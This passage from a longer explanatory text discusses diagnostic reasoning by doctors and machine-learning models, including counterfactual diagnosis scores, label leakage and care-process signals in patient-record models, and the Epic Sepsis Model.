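In their survey, Morgan and colleagues also measured how far a test result moved practitioners' estimates of the chance of disease. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a result should multiply the odds of disease, such as the 4 for fever in the invented hospital. Practitioners treated a positive test for cardiac ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart, as if its likelihood ratio were 21, while the evidence supports a value between 2.0 and 2.7. For a patient who starts with a 10% chance of the disease, a ratio of 21 raises that chance to 70%, while the supported values raise it to 23% at most. Practitioners did not overreact to every test, since their implied ratio for urine cultures was 9.0, the correct value.

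Confusing predictive reasoning, from cause to effect, with diagnostic reasoning, from effect to cause, may cause such errors. In the invented hospital, a doctor who confused the two would estimate a feverish patient's risk of disease at 80% instead of 31%. The survey did not check for this confusion, and it cannot fully explain the errors, because the practitioners' estimates were already too high before the test.

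Doctors may also misjudge causes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggests that, like other people, they may see a causal link between a possible cause and an outcome because both are common. If a doctor prescribes a drug to nearly everyone with a cold and nearly everyone recovers, the drug will seem to work, even if patients would have recovered just as often without it.

### How often diagnoses go wrong

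The best recent estimate of diagnostic error in general hospital patients comes from Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*. They reviewed the records of 347 adults admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022, and counted an error whenever staff had missed an opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis. They found errors in the care of 52 patients (15%). Of these, 43 were harmed, usually through a longer stay, a temporary illness or additional treatment, and five suffered major harm.

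The error rate depends on who reviews the cases. The two reviewers independently found an error in only 18 patients, and they settled most of the other cases in discussion with senior colleagues. A recent American study with similar methods found errors in 7% of medical inpatients, perhaps because it used a narrower definition. Figures for emergency departments are even less certain. An American government report suggested that more than 7.4 million emergency patients a year may receive a wrong diagnosis, but *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that this number was extrapolated from four small studies outside the United States.

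In 40 of the 52 Swiss cases, doctors had considered the correct diagnosis too late or not at all. Croskerry and others blame such failures largely on biases in fast, intuitive thinking, while Norman, Schmidt and Mamede blame gaps in knowledge of particular diseases. Trials of teaching support the second explanation. Courses on reasoning and bias have had little or no effect on accuracy, whereas practice in telling similar diseases apart made doctors less prone to bias.

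### How far the contrast holds

Doctors, like machine-learning models, rely on associations much of the time. But when an association looks doubtful, a doctor can ask whether the suspected disease could have produced the findings, and then go back to the patient for more evidence. A fitted model can use only the data that staff have already entered.

Doctors often fail to use this advantage. In 31 of the 52 Swiss cases they ordered a necessary test late or never, and in 30 they did not properly follow up an important finding from the physical examination. One patient, who had been living independently, arrived after two weeks of mental decline. An earlier scan had suggested vascular dementia. The next morning, during physiotherapy, the patient twice froze and began to twitch, which dementia does not readily explain. The doctors spent the following days repeating the scan and examining the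 spinal fluid, and only then recorded the brain's electrical activity, which pointed to epilepsy. The patient improved rapidly on an epilepsy drug.

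## Does it help to rank diseases by the symptoms they explain?

A doctor who suspects a disease can check whether it would explain the patient's findings. A program can calculate something similar if it contains a model of which diseases cause which symptoms. Richens and colleagues at Babylon Health, a London company with a symptom-checking service, used such a model to rank diseases in two ways, by posterior probability and by how many of the patient's symptoms each disease explains. The second ranking was more accurate on written test cases, but it improved the choice of the top disease only slightly. Because experts had built the model by hand, the result is also weak evidence about models trained on patient records.

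### A likely disease that causes none of the symptoms

Richens and colleagues give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among elderly smokers, so its posterior probability is high. But it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest a diagnosis such as angina, which is chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart. Emphysema and the symptoms occur together mainly because of confounders such as smoking, which damages both the lungs and the heart's arteries.

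Suppose that, of 1,000 smokers, 700 have emphysema and 100 have angina, and that having one does not make the other more likely. Angina causes chest pain in 80% of those who have it, and emphysema never does. Other causes, such as a strained muscle, cause chest pain in 5% of all the smokers.

| Cause of chest pain | Smokers with angina | Smokers without angina |
|---|---|---|
| Angina only | 76 | 0 |
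| Angina and another cause | 4 | 0 |
| Another cause only | 1 | 45 |
| No pain | 19 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

In all, 126 smokers have chest pain, so P(pain) = 0.126. Of these, 81 have angina, so angina's posterior probability is 81/126 = 0.64. Emphysema stays at 0.70, because in this example the pain is no evidence for or against it. Both probabilities are correct, but a program that ranks diseases by posterior probability puts emphysema first even though it cannot have caused the pain.

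The 70% is deliberately high. If fewer than 64% of the smokers had emphysema, angina would already come first.

### Three requirements for a score

Richens and colleagues want a score for how likely a disease is to be causing the symptoms, and they set three requirements. The score should be proportional to the disease's posterior probability, since a disease the patient probably does not have is a poor explanation (consistency). A disease that cannot cause any of the patient's symptoms should score zero (causality). A disease should score higher if it explains more of the symptoms (simplicity). The posterior probability itself meets only the first requirement.

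*Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019), an earlier version of the paper that includes the proofs, multiplies a disease's posterior probability by the number of symptoms the disease would account for, on average, if the patient had it. The score is "proportional" to the posterior probability, but the multiple differs between diseases, so the ranking can change. For example, a disease with a probability of 0.5 that would account for three symptoms scores 1.5, so it ranks above one with a probability of 0.9 that would account for only one. Whether the less likely disease should come first depends on what the doctor wants the list for.

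### Removing a disease in thought

The two scores that Richens and colleagues propose use counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if something had been different. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) describes a three-step ladder proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with association at the bottom, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top. The paper places most diagnostic AI on the bottom step.

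Removing angina from all 1,000 smokers would be an intervention, and it would reduce the number with chest pain from 126 to 50. A counterfactual question is whether someone who already has chest pain would still have it without angina. The probability that the pain would be gone is P(no pain | pain, do(no angina)), where "pain" describes the actual patient and "no pain" describes the same patient in an imagined world without angina.

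Expected disablement is the number of symptoms one would expect to disappear after curing the disease and changing nothing else:

expected disablement of D = Σ (number of symptoms that disappear) × P(S′ | findings, do(no D)).

Here S′ is one possible set of symptoms after the cure, and the sum runs over all such sets. With a single symptom, the score is the chance that it disappears. Among the 126 smokers with pain, curing angina would relieve the 76 whose pain has no other cause, so angina scores 76/126 = 0.60. Curing emphysema would relieve nobody, so emphysema scores 0, which reverses the ranking.

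Expected sufficiency is the number of symptoms one would expect to remain after removing every cause except the disease:

expected sufficiency of D = Σ (number of symptoms that remain) × P(S′ | findings, do(no causes other than D)).

With only angina left, 80 of the 126 smokers would still have pain, so angina scores 80/126 = 0.63. Emphysema again scores 0.

The two scores for angina differ because four smokers have pain from both angina and another cause. Curing only their angina would not relieve the pain, although angina alone would be enough to cause it. In an extreme case, a patient has two diseases that are each certain to cause the same symptom. Curing just one would leave the symptom, so both diseases have an expected disablement of 0, even though both explain the symptom.

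Expected sufficiency avoids that problem, but if a symptom appears only when two diseases are present together, both score 0 because neither can produce it alone. Richens and colleagues recommend expected disablement when a disease may not be enough on its own to cause its symptoms. In their tests, the two scores performed almost identically.

### The network behind the scores

To calculate either score, a program needs information on which symptoms each disease can cause and how reliably. Richens and colleagues used a Bayesian network with three layers, covering hundreds of diseases, symptoms and risk factors. Arrows run from risk factors such as smoking to diseases, and from diseases to symptoms, but never within a layer. Many early diagnostic systems had only the disease and symptom layers. The arrows must show cause and effect, which an ordinary Bayesian network doesn't require, because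 otherwise the imagined cure would make no sense.

The network is a noisy-OR model. "OR" means that any one cause is enough to produce a symptom, and "noisy" means that each cause can randomly fail to produce it. The probability of failure, λ, is 0.2 for angina and chest pain. A "leak" stands for all the causes outside the network. In the invented case, the leak produces pain 5% of the time, so its failure probability is 0.95. A symptom is absent only if every cause that is present fails, so the program multiplies the failure probabilities. This gives P(no pain | angina) = 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, which matches the 19 smokers in the table who have angina but no pain.

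Richens and colleagues derive a formula for each score in such a network. With one symptom, which the patient has, the formulas reduce to

expected disablement = P(disease and no symptom) × (1/λ − 1) / P(symptom) = 0.019 × 4 / 0.126 = 0.60

expected sufficiency = P(disease) × (1 − λ) / P(symptom) = 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.126 = 0.63.

With more symptoms, the program adds up one term for every subset of them. The formulas come from a "twin network", which has two copies of the model, one for the actual patient and one for the imagined patient. The copies share random failures because the imagined patient has to be the same person. If a strained muscle hurts in one copy, it must also hurt in the other.

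For a symptom that ten diseases can cause, a full probability table needs an entry for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of diseases, while a noisy-OR network needs only ten failure probabilities and one for the leak. Developers can also adjust how common each disease is without changing the probabilities that link it to its symptoms. Saurabh Johri explains in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019) that Babylon's model has to reflect the local burden of disease, because a patient with vomiting, fever and diarrhoea is less likely to have malaria in London than in Rwanda.

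In return, the researchers have to make strong assumptions. Causes in a noisy-OR network never cancel each other out, so the network has no direct way to represent a drug that removes a fever. Whether one cause fails to produce a symptom also doesn't depend on whether the others fail. Richens and colleagues expect real causes to interact sometimes, but assume independence is a good approximation.

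### Tests on written cases

Richens and colleagues tested the rankings on 1,671 vignettes, short written cases that give a patient's symptoms, medical history, age and sex. A doctor wrote each vignette to represent a typical patient with a particular disease, and several other doctors checked that it was realistic. The researchers used vignettes instead of patient records because errors in recorded diagnoses would make the labels unreliable. A separate team of doctors and epidemiologists supplied the network's numbers, using disease statistics, medical sources and doctors' estimates. Both rankings used the same network, so any difference between them came from how they scored the diseases.

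Expected sufficiency ranked the correct disease first slightly more often than the posterior ranking did, in 53.4% of cases compared with 50.9%, according to the detailed results that Richens and colleagues give in the earlier version. The gap was wider for the top five diseases, which included the correct one in 87.0% of cases with expected sufficiency and 82.3% with the posterior ranking. For lists longer than five, expected sufficiency reduced the number of missed diagnoses by about 30%. It ranked the correct disease higher than the posterior ranking did in 412 cases, lower in 31, and in the same place in 1,228.

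The results also depended on how common the disease was in people of the patient's age and sex:

| Disease | Cases | Average place, posterior ranking | Average place, expected sufficiency | Cases in which expected sufficiency ranked it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 131 | 2.85 | 2.50 | 15% |
| Common | 413 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 19% |
| Uncommon | 546 | 3.72 | 3.01 | 25% |
| Rare | 353 | 4.35 | 3.72 | 29% |
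| Very rare | 210 | 5.45 | 4.38 | 33% |
| Extremely rare | 18 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 28% |

Rare diseases probably benefit more because more common diseases tend to rank above them, and the new scores push down common diseases that explain few of the symptoms. The figures of 29% and 33% don't measure gains in accuracy, because they count a move from ninth place to eighth the same as a move from second to first. Even for very rare diseases, the average gain was only about one place.

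In a second experiment, 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the vignettes, and 159 on average. They could list as many diseases as they wanted for each case. The program then produced a list of the same length, and an answer counted as correct if the list included the right disease. On average the doctors were right 71.4% of the time, the posterior ranking 72.5%, and expected sufficiency 77.3%. The gap between the two rankings is wider here than when only the top-ranked disease counts, because the doctors listed an average of 2.58 diseases.

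Expected sufficiency scored higher than 32 of the 44 doctors and drew with one. The number who scored higher than it is 12 in the paper's text, but the results table implies 11, which fits the total. Chance could explain many of these differences. At a 95% confidence level, expected sufficiency matched or beat only 20 of the doctors, while four doctors matched or beat it. The doctors tended to do better than the program on easy cases and worse on hard ones. Richens and colleagues therefore expect a doctor and the program together to do better than either alone, but they did not test this.

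The comparison was not entirely equal. The doctors could read case notes that the program could not use, which helped them. But they could not question or examine a patient or order a test, as doctors normally would when a case is unclear.

*Author Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021) fixes several errors in the published paper. It adds the missing figures for extremely rare diseases and changes the number of ties for very common diseases from 131 to 109. The accuracy figures stayed the same. The original paper declared no competing interests, but the correction states that all three researchers were employees of Babylon Health. *Counterfactual measure for medical diagnosis* (Johri, Lee and Richens) is a patent describing the method, so the researchers and the company had a commercial interest in its success.

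### What the vignettes reward

The vignettes may favour the new scores, because each vignette is written to represent a single disease, and only that disease counts as correct. A smoker in a vignette about angina could easily have emphysema as well, but a program that listed only emphysema would get no credit.

Real patients often have several diseases, and a doctor may want to find all of them. In the invented case, about 88 of the 126 smokers with chest pain have emphysema. The two new scores are useful for explaining the chest pain, but posterior probability is better for finding out what else is wrong with these smokers, since emphysema would score 0 on both new scores even if it were certain. A disease that causes none of today's symptoms may still be dangerous or treatable, which is why doctors screen people who feel well.

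It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on counterfactuals. A simpler program could discard every disease that has no arrow to any of the patient's symptoms, and rank the rest by posterior probability. This would also put angina first in the invented case. But suppose emphysema caused chest pain in 1% of the people who have it. The simpler program would then keep emphysema and rank it first, with a posterior probability of 0.71. The expected disablement of emphysema would be only 0.05, because it would rarely be the cause of the pain. The new scores should therefore do better when many diseases have a weak link to a symptom. Richens and colleagues tested the new scores only against the ordinary posterior ranking, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

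### Could a model learn the scores from records?

Richens and colleagues present their results as evidence that machine learning needs causal reasoning. But the posterior ranking in their experiments came from the same expert-built causal network as the others. They did not test a model fitted to patient records, such as a neural network, which might have done better or worse than any of these rankings.

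A model trained only on records could not calculate the new scores. The invented hospital's records fit either direction of causation, but the disease's score depends on which is true. If the disease causes fever, curing the disease would relieve 60 of the 260 fevers, so a noisy-OR network would give the disease an expected disablement of 60/260 = 0.23. If fever causes the disease, the cure would relieve no fevers, and the score would be 0.

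Even knowing the direction of cause and effect is not enough to determine the score. Suppose the disease causes fever and no confounder links them. If all 100 patients with the disease were cured, 20 would have a fever, the rate among people without the disease. If those 20 are among the 80 who have a fever now, the other 60 would lose theirs. But the disease might also suppress fever in some patients. In the most extreme case, the 20 are the patients who have no fever now, so all 80 current fevers would disappear and the score would be 80/260 = 0.31. A noisy-OR network rules this out by assuming that diseases never suppress symptoms. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that data alone generally cannot settle counterfactual questions.

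In *Causality in digital medicine* (Nature Communications, 2021), an interview with four researchers, Richens says that non-causal methods are appropriate for many tasks and that causal methods need more expert knowledge and validation. Ben Glocker, who works on medical imaging, adds that many causal assumptions cannot be tested.

### Outside scrutiny and later work

Outsiders can only partly check the study. The code released with the paper, Babylon Health's *counterfactual-diagnosis*, reproduces the results from stored outputs, but the networks supplied with it are random and the vignettes omit the names of the diseases and symptoms. Researchers can use the code to try the scores on their own networks, but not to judge whether the medical network was sound. The study also did not test Babylon's product, which used a different network.

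An earlier study, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018) by Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, drew more direct criticism. It compared Babylon's system with a small group of doctors. In *Paper Review* (2018), the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera objected that the study used only cases within the system's capabilities, that some of the people playing patients worked for Babylon, and that there were no statistical tests. One doctor also did much worse than the others, and without that doctor the human average was higher than Babylon's on every measure in the main comparison.

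The 2020 study had many more doctors and cases, included statistical tests, and compared the doctors with the program using lists of the same length. But it still used written cases, in which someone has already decided which symptoms are worth mentioning. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it vaguely, or mention several unrelated to the disease.

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Several models discuss a case report from the viewpoints of different medical specialties, and the system edits findings in the report to test how well they support each diagnosis. The method improved accuracy, and the edits seemed most effective when they changed a finding that pointed to one candidate disease and not the others. Two physicians also judged the explanations more coherent than those of a baseline system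 and found fewer factual errors in them.

However, Richens and colleagues imagine removing a disease and calculate which symptoms would remain, whereas the newer system changes a finding and reconsiders the diagnosis. If the diagnosis changes, the finding influenced the language models' answer, but the disease may not have caused the finding.

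## Does a model detect the disease or the care it set off?

A model trained on patient records usually detects some of both the disease and the care it set off, and its AUROC does not show how much of each. Once staff suspect a disease, they order tests, start treatments and write notes, all of which can become inputs. The model can then predict the disease from the staff's response to it.

A model can detect the care instead of the disease in two ways. One is label leakage, as when the model uses diagnosis codes recorded after the moment of prediction. The other is when it relies on care-process signals, such as test orders, which may already be in the record at that moment, but only because someone suspected the disease. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that checking when each input became available catches leakage but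 not care-process signals.

### Codes from after discharge

Ramadan and colleagues illustrate leakage with a patient who arrives with abdominal pain. Staff later diagnose appendicitis, and the patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day the only diagnosis available is unspecified abdominal pain, but the final list of codes also includes appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest. A model that predicts the death from the final list is using information that was not available on the first day.

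To measure how much this hindsight helps prediction, the researchers trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital for 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, using only diagnosis codes. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and the other two reached 0.971 and 0.973. These results are better than those of published models that also used many other parts of the record. The codes with the highest odds ratios included cardiac arrest (220), brain death (113) and an encounter for palliative care (98), and a warning that depends on a code for brain death comes too late to help the patient.

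Another influential code in one of the models was for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff tend to document such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code may have indicated a low risk of death. If so, it was informative because it reflected what staff chose to record rather than an effect of the injury.

The same mistake is common in published research. The researchers reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Of these, 92 predicted something about the current hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 used diagnosis codes from that same stay as inputs, although the documentation for both databases states that the codes are assigned after discharge. The review does not show how much worse the 37 studies' results would be without the codes. Some of the codes describe long-standing conditions,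 such as diabetes, that staff would have known about from the start.

These studies mostly predicted outcomes such as death, but a diagnostic model can have the same fault, perhaps in a worse form, because its label is often one of the discharge codes. Suppose developers want to detect appendicitis on arrival and use the other codes from the stay as inputs. A code for peritonitis, which a burst appendix can cause, or for removal of the appendix would almost reveal the diagnosis. Neither code would exist while the patient was still in the emergency department, so the model would do very well in testing but have few useful inputs in practice.

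Such inputs are hard to remove. American hospitals mark whether each coded condition was present on admission, but this mark does not show which codes are safe to use. Coders add it after they have assigned the code, so a condition can be marked as present even if nobody knew about it when the patient arrived. Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on the time when the record system stored each entry. Codes from earlier stays can also be suitable, if nobody changes them later while settling a bill with an insurer.

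### Predicting from hospital bills

A model with no leaked inputs can still depend heavily on signals from the care process. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model could predict from only administrative data and the actions of staff. The billing data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The inputs were the patient's demographic details, the circumstances of the admission and the charges from the first calendar day. The data contained no test results, vital signs or notes.

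| Outcome | AUROC with billing data | AUROC of published models with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The first-day bill of one patient with a heart attack lists an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, aspirin, the blood thinner heparin and the heart drug metoprolol. It gives no test results, but a doctor could guess from it that staff suspected a heart attack. It also lists two blood cultures and an antibiotic, so staff were probably considering an infection too.

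The figure of 0.89 reflects more than doctors' suspicion. Much of the performance came from demographic and admission details, and some charges, such as one for a ventilator, reveal a lot about the patient's condition. The comparison with full records is also indirect, because the published models used different patients from two hospitals. Those models also had a full 24 hours of data, whereas the billing model had only half an hour for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues treat their results as a benchmark that a model with access to full records should clearly beat before its developers claim that it can guide doctors' decisions about individual patients.

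A model that relies on orders can also mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still give the patient a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor then orders more tests to explain the high risk, the new records will no longer resemble the ones used in training.

### The time of a test and its result

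Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to compare how well the timing and the results of laboratory tests predicted who would be alive three years later. For each type of test, one model used the results, and another used the hour and day of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type. Both models also included age, sex and race. Timing, results or both improved predictions for 174 types of test, and for 118 of these (68%), timing predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

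White blood cell counts, which can be abnormal because of infection, leukaemia or other diseases, show how large the effect can be:

| When the test took place | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 p.m. | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 p.m. | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Low | 97.4% |
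| At least a year after the previous test | High | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal result at 4 a.m. did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 p.m., because nearly everyone doctors see at 4 a.m. is seriously ill. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the difference.

Ordering any of 22 of the 272 tests in the study, including cholesterol and prostate tests, was associated with better survival, probably because doctors at these hospitals often order them at routine check-ups. The amount of data in a record can also indicate how ill a patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with a life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days in the previous year as healthy patients, after adjustment for age, diagnosis and other factors.

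Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, each covering one type of test, so timing may add less to a model that has the whole record. They also predicted survival rather than a diagnosis. Some laboratory values rise and fall over the day for biological reasons, so the hour of a test carries some biological information as well as information about the care process.

### How much do testing patterns contribute?

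*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much testing patterns contributed to the predictions of a model designed to limit their influence. The study used the records of 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a hospital in Munich. The model predicted which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within two years.

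The model used only 39 routine blood tests, with same-day repeats averaged and missing values filled in with estimates. It therefore could not detect which tests doctors had left out, but it could still detect how many days had tests and how far apart those days were.

The full model had an average AUROC of 0.734. A model that used only the number of tests and the period they covered reached 0.649, so testing patterns alone were clearly better than guessing. The test results evidently added information that the testing pattern lacked, but the full model's performance can't be divided into a part due to care and a part due to the body, because sicker patients tend to have both more tests and more abnormal results.

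The researchers also put the results into the wrong columns, so that a potassium value might appear as an albumin value. The amount of testing stayed the same, but the AUROC fell to 0.57, which suggests that the model relied heavily on the results themselves. That is lower than the 0.649 from testing patterns alone, probably because the misplaced values made its predictions worse, so the fall does not isolate the contribution of testing patterns.

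Tests done shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that led to it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without complications recorded in the first 90 days after the blood tests. The AUROC for death stayed at 0.70, while the AUROC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Part of that fall may be due to the short course of infections rather than to doctors' suspicion when they ordered the tests. An infection can develop and resolve within days, and blood tests are little help in predicting one that begins months later.

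Even if a model's inputs contain no signals of the care process, its labels may. A patient who visits often has more opportunities to have a complication recorded. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues, 2024) mentions that American clinics need a code for sleep apnoea to get paid for a sleep apnoea test. A model trained with that code as its label could learn to predict which patients doctors wanted to test.

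### The case for using a doctor's suspicion

Agniel and colleagues object to treating care-process signals as noise. A test order at 4 a.m. reflects a doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, much of which the record doesn't otherwise capture. A model that leaves out the order loses information about the patient's health.

This information is useful for ranking patients already under investigation or deciding how many staff and beds a hospital will need. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest another use. If a model based on doctors' actions after a lung scan gives a low risk, and a model that reads the scan gives a high one, the doctors or the second model may have missed something, so someone should look again.

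Such a signal is useful but limited. Suppose doctors at the invented hospital order a certain blood test mainly when they suspect the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ordered | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Test not ordered | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A model whose only input was the order would give a probability of 70/160 = 44% to patients with an order and 30/840 = 3.6% to the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.80, the same as the fever model's. A manager who wanted to know how many patients might need treatment that night could use either model.

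But if the hospital runs the model in the morning, before a doctor has seen anyone, there are no orders yet. The model then gives every patient a 3.6% risk, predicts 36 cases when there are 100, and has an AUROC of 0.5. The fever model would still work, as long as someone had taken the patients' temperatures. The order model is not much help later in the day either, because the 30 patients whose disease the doctors have missed all get the low score, although they would benefit most from a second opinion.

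The model also fails at a hospital where doctors order the test for every patient on arrival. It gives every patient there a 44% risk, so it predicts about 440 cases where there are 100. Hospitals are likely to differ in how often doctors order the test. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* notes that ordering may vary with a country's practices, a hospital's resources and a doctor's attitude to uncertainty.

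### Patients nobody suspects

Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, describe how a model could make a missed diagnosis worse. A doctor who does not suspect sepsis does not order the relevant tests. Without them, the model estimates a low risk, which reassures the doctor and delays the tests further. The researchers call this an awareness deadlock. They present it as a plausible danger and did not document any cases.

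The way a model handles missing results can create this problem. In one sepsis model with a reported AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, the developers had replaced every missing value with −9,999. Doctors often measure lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis, because they are worried about a patient. A lactate value of −9,999 is impossible, so the model can use it to detect that nobody ordered the test.

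In the data Prasad and colleagues used to train their own models, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate result, compared with 1% of patients with sepsis. A model could therefore do well by treating a missing result as evidence against sepsis. But most of these sepsis cases were selected using criteria that included a discharge diagnosis, so staff had recognised them at some point. A patient with unrecognised sepsis would be more likely to have no lactate result, and the model would then wrongly assign a low risk.

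To try to avoid this problem, the researchers used models that rely only on what is known when a patient first arrives in the emergency department. One used age, sex and vital signs, which are available for nearly everyone, and had an AUROC of 0.77 in patients kept back for testing. A second model added the patient's major long-term illnesses and three yes-or-no questions, and reached 0.83. Its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.83 at four hospitals in a later period. With a low threshold, suitable for screening, it detected an average of 79% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 33% of the other patients.

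Even the second model relies partly on people's suspicions, because one of its questions is whether anyone was concerned about a bacterial infection before the patient arrived. Reviewers answered the questions from written notes, and busy staff might answer them less carefully. Leaving out test orders may partly explain the second model's lower AUROC, but the −9,999 model was tested on other patients, so the difference between the two figures does not show how large that effect is.

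A similar problem can arise after doctors have begun testing. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) finds that the risk scores of an intensive care model in everyday use depended partly on how recently staff had ordered laboratory tests. A falling score could therefore suggest that a patient was improving when the data were merely out of date. An earlier study simulated evenly spaced measurements in stored records and found only a minor effect, so tests on past data may underestimate the problem.

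### Checks before a model is used

Yang and colleagues propose that developers state when doctors will use a model and what it should predict, then test it under those conditions. To prevent leakage, developers should preserve the data as staff could have seen them at each moment. A blood sample may be taken at 8 a.m., analysed at 10 and visible to doctors at 11, so a prediction at 9 must not use the result. If someone corrects the value the next day, the test should still use the original.

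Developers should also find out why staff recorded each important input. A nurse may record the same temperature on a routine round or because the patient seemed ill. Removing test orders from the inputs is therefore not enough, because suspicion of illness also affects when staff take measurements.

If a model is supposed to help before anyone suspects a disease, developers should test it on predictions from before the first sign of suspicion. Nobody can observe the moment when a doctor first becomes concerned, so Yang and colleagues use a substitute that they call a recognition proxy:

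| Recognition proxy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A suspicion in the notes | Closest to the doctor's thinking | Staff may write it down late or not at all |
| An order for a relevant test | Has a clear time | May be routine |
| The start of treatment | Is fairly well defined | Usually comes late |
| A diagnosis code | Is easy to extract | May date from after the outcome |

Because each proxy has a weakness, developers should repeat the test with several of them. A model's measured performance can depend heavily on which period the test covers. An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, did no better than guessing once researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning. But a drop in AUROC does not directly measure how much a model relied on doctors' judgement, because excluding later predictions also changes which patients are in the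 test and how common the disease is among them.

A developer who claims that a model detects a problem before staff do needs stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest asking independent reviewers to read each record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened next. Suppose a patient is recovering from pancreatic surgery. The reviewers see no sign of trouble in the midnight version of the record, but they do in the 6 a.m. version, and staff order a scan at 2 p.m. An alert at 9 a.m. would have detected the problem five hours before the order. An alert at 11 p.m. the night before would have been a forecast. An alert at 3 a.m. would be hard to classify, because the problem became recognisable between midnight and 6 a.m.

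Finally, the hospital that plans to use the model should run it on live data without showing staff the results. This reveals delays and missing inputs that stored records can hide, and it prevents the alerts from changing what staff do. Yang and colleagues proposed this framework but did not apply it to any data, and they acknowledge that the cost and reliability of the reviews still need testing.

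*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) shows that comparing hospitals is a limited way to separate the disease from the care. If a model has captured only what is happening in patients' bodies, patients it represents in the same way should have the same outcomes at every hospital. If outcomes differ, at least one of the assumptions behind this test is wrong, but the result does not show which one, or that patients' biology differs. Matching outcomes support the assumptions jointly without proving any one of them. Adding test orders to the model may improve its predictions, but in general it does not separate the disease from the care.

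Like the fever table, the invented hospital's table of test orders has more than one possible explanation. The doctors may have ordered the test because they noticed something about the patients that nobody wrote down, or a rule may have required it for everyone from a nursing home, where the disease happened to be more common.

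## What did a widely used sepsis model detect?

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model mostly detected sepsis that clinicians had already begun to investigate or treat. The second version is much better at detecting sepsis before clinicians act, though most of its alerts are still false alarms. Epic Systems, an American supplier of patient-record software, released the two versions in 2018 and 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 health care organisations still had the first, according to Epic's figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

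### When does sepsis begin?

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Karandeep Singh, who helped to evaluate the model, says in Kelly Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but are often unsure while it is developing. Anyone who trains or tests a sepsis model therefore needs a rule for deciding who had it and when it began.

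Developers can label sepsis cases using the diagnosis codes from the hospital bill. Codes alone rarely label a patient without sepsis as having it, but they miss many patients who do, according to *Validation of a machine learning algorithm for early severe sepsis prediction*. The codes also don't include a time of day, so developers must take the time of onset from something else in the record, such as the first antibiotic.

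Clinical criteria rely on measurements and orders instead. The most common in research is Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016. As Wong, Currey and colleagues applied it, a patient has a suspected infection if staff order a culture of blood or another body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics at around the same time. The patient has sepsis if a score of organ function also worsens by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. This label still depends on what staff do, so a patient with sepsis who never received antibiotics would count as not having it.

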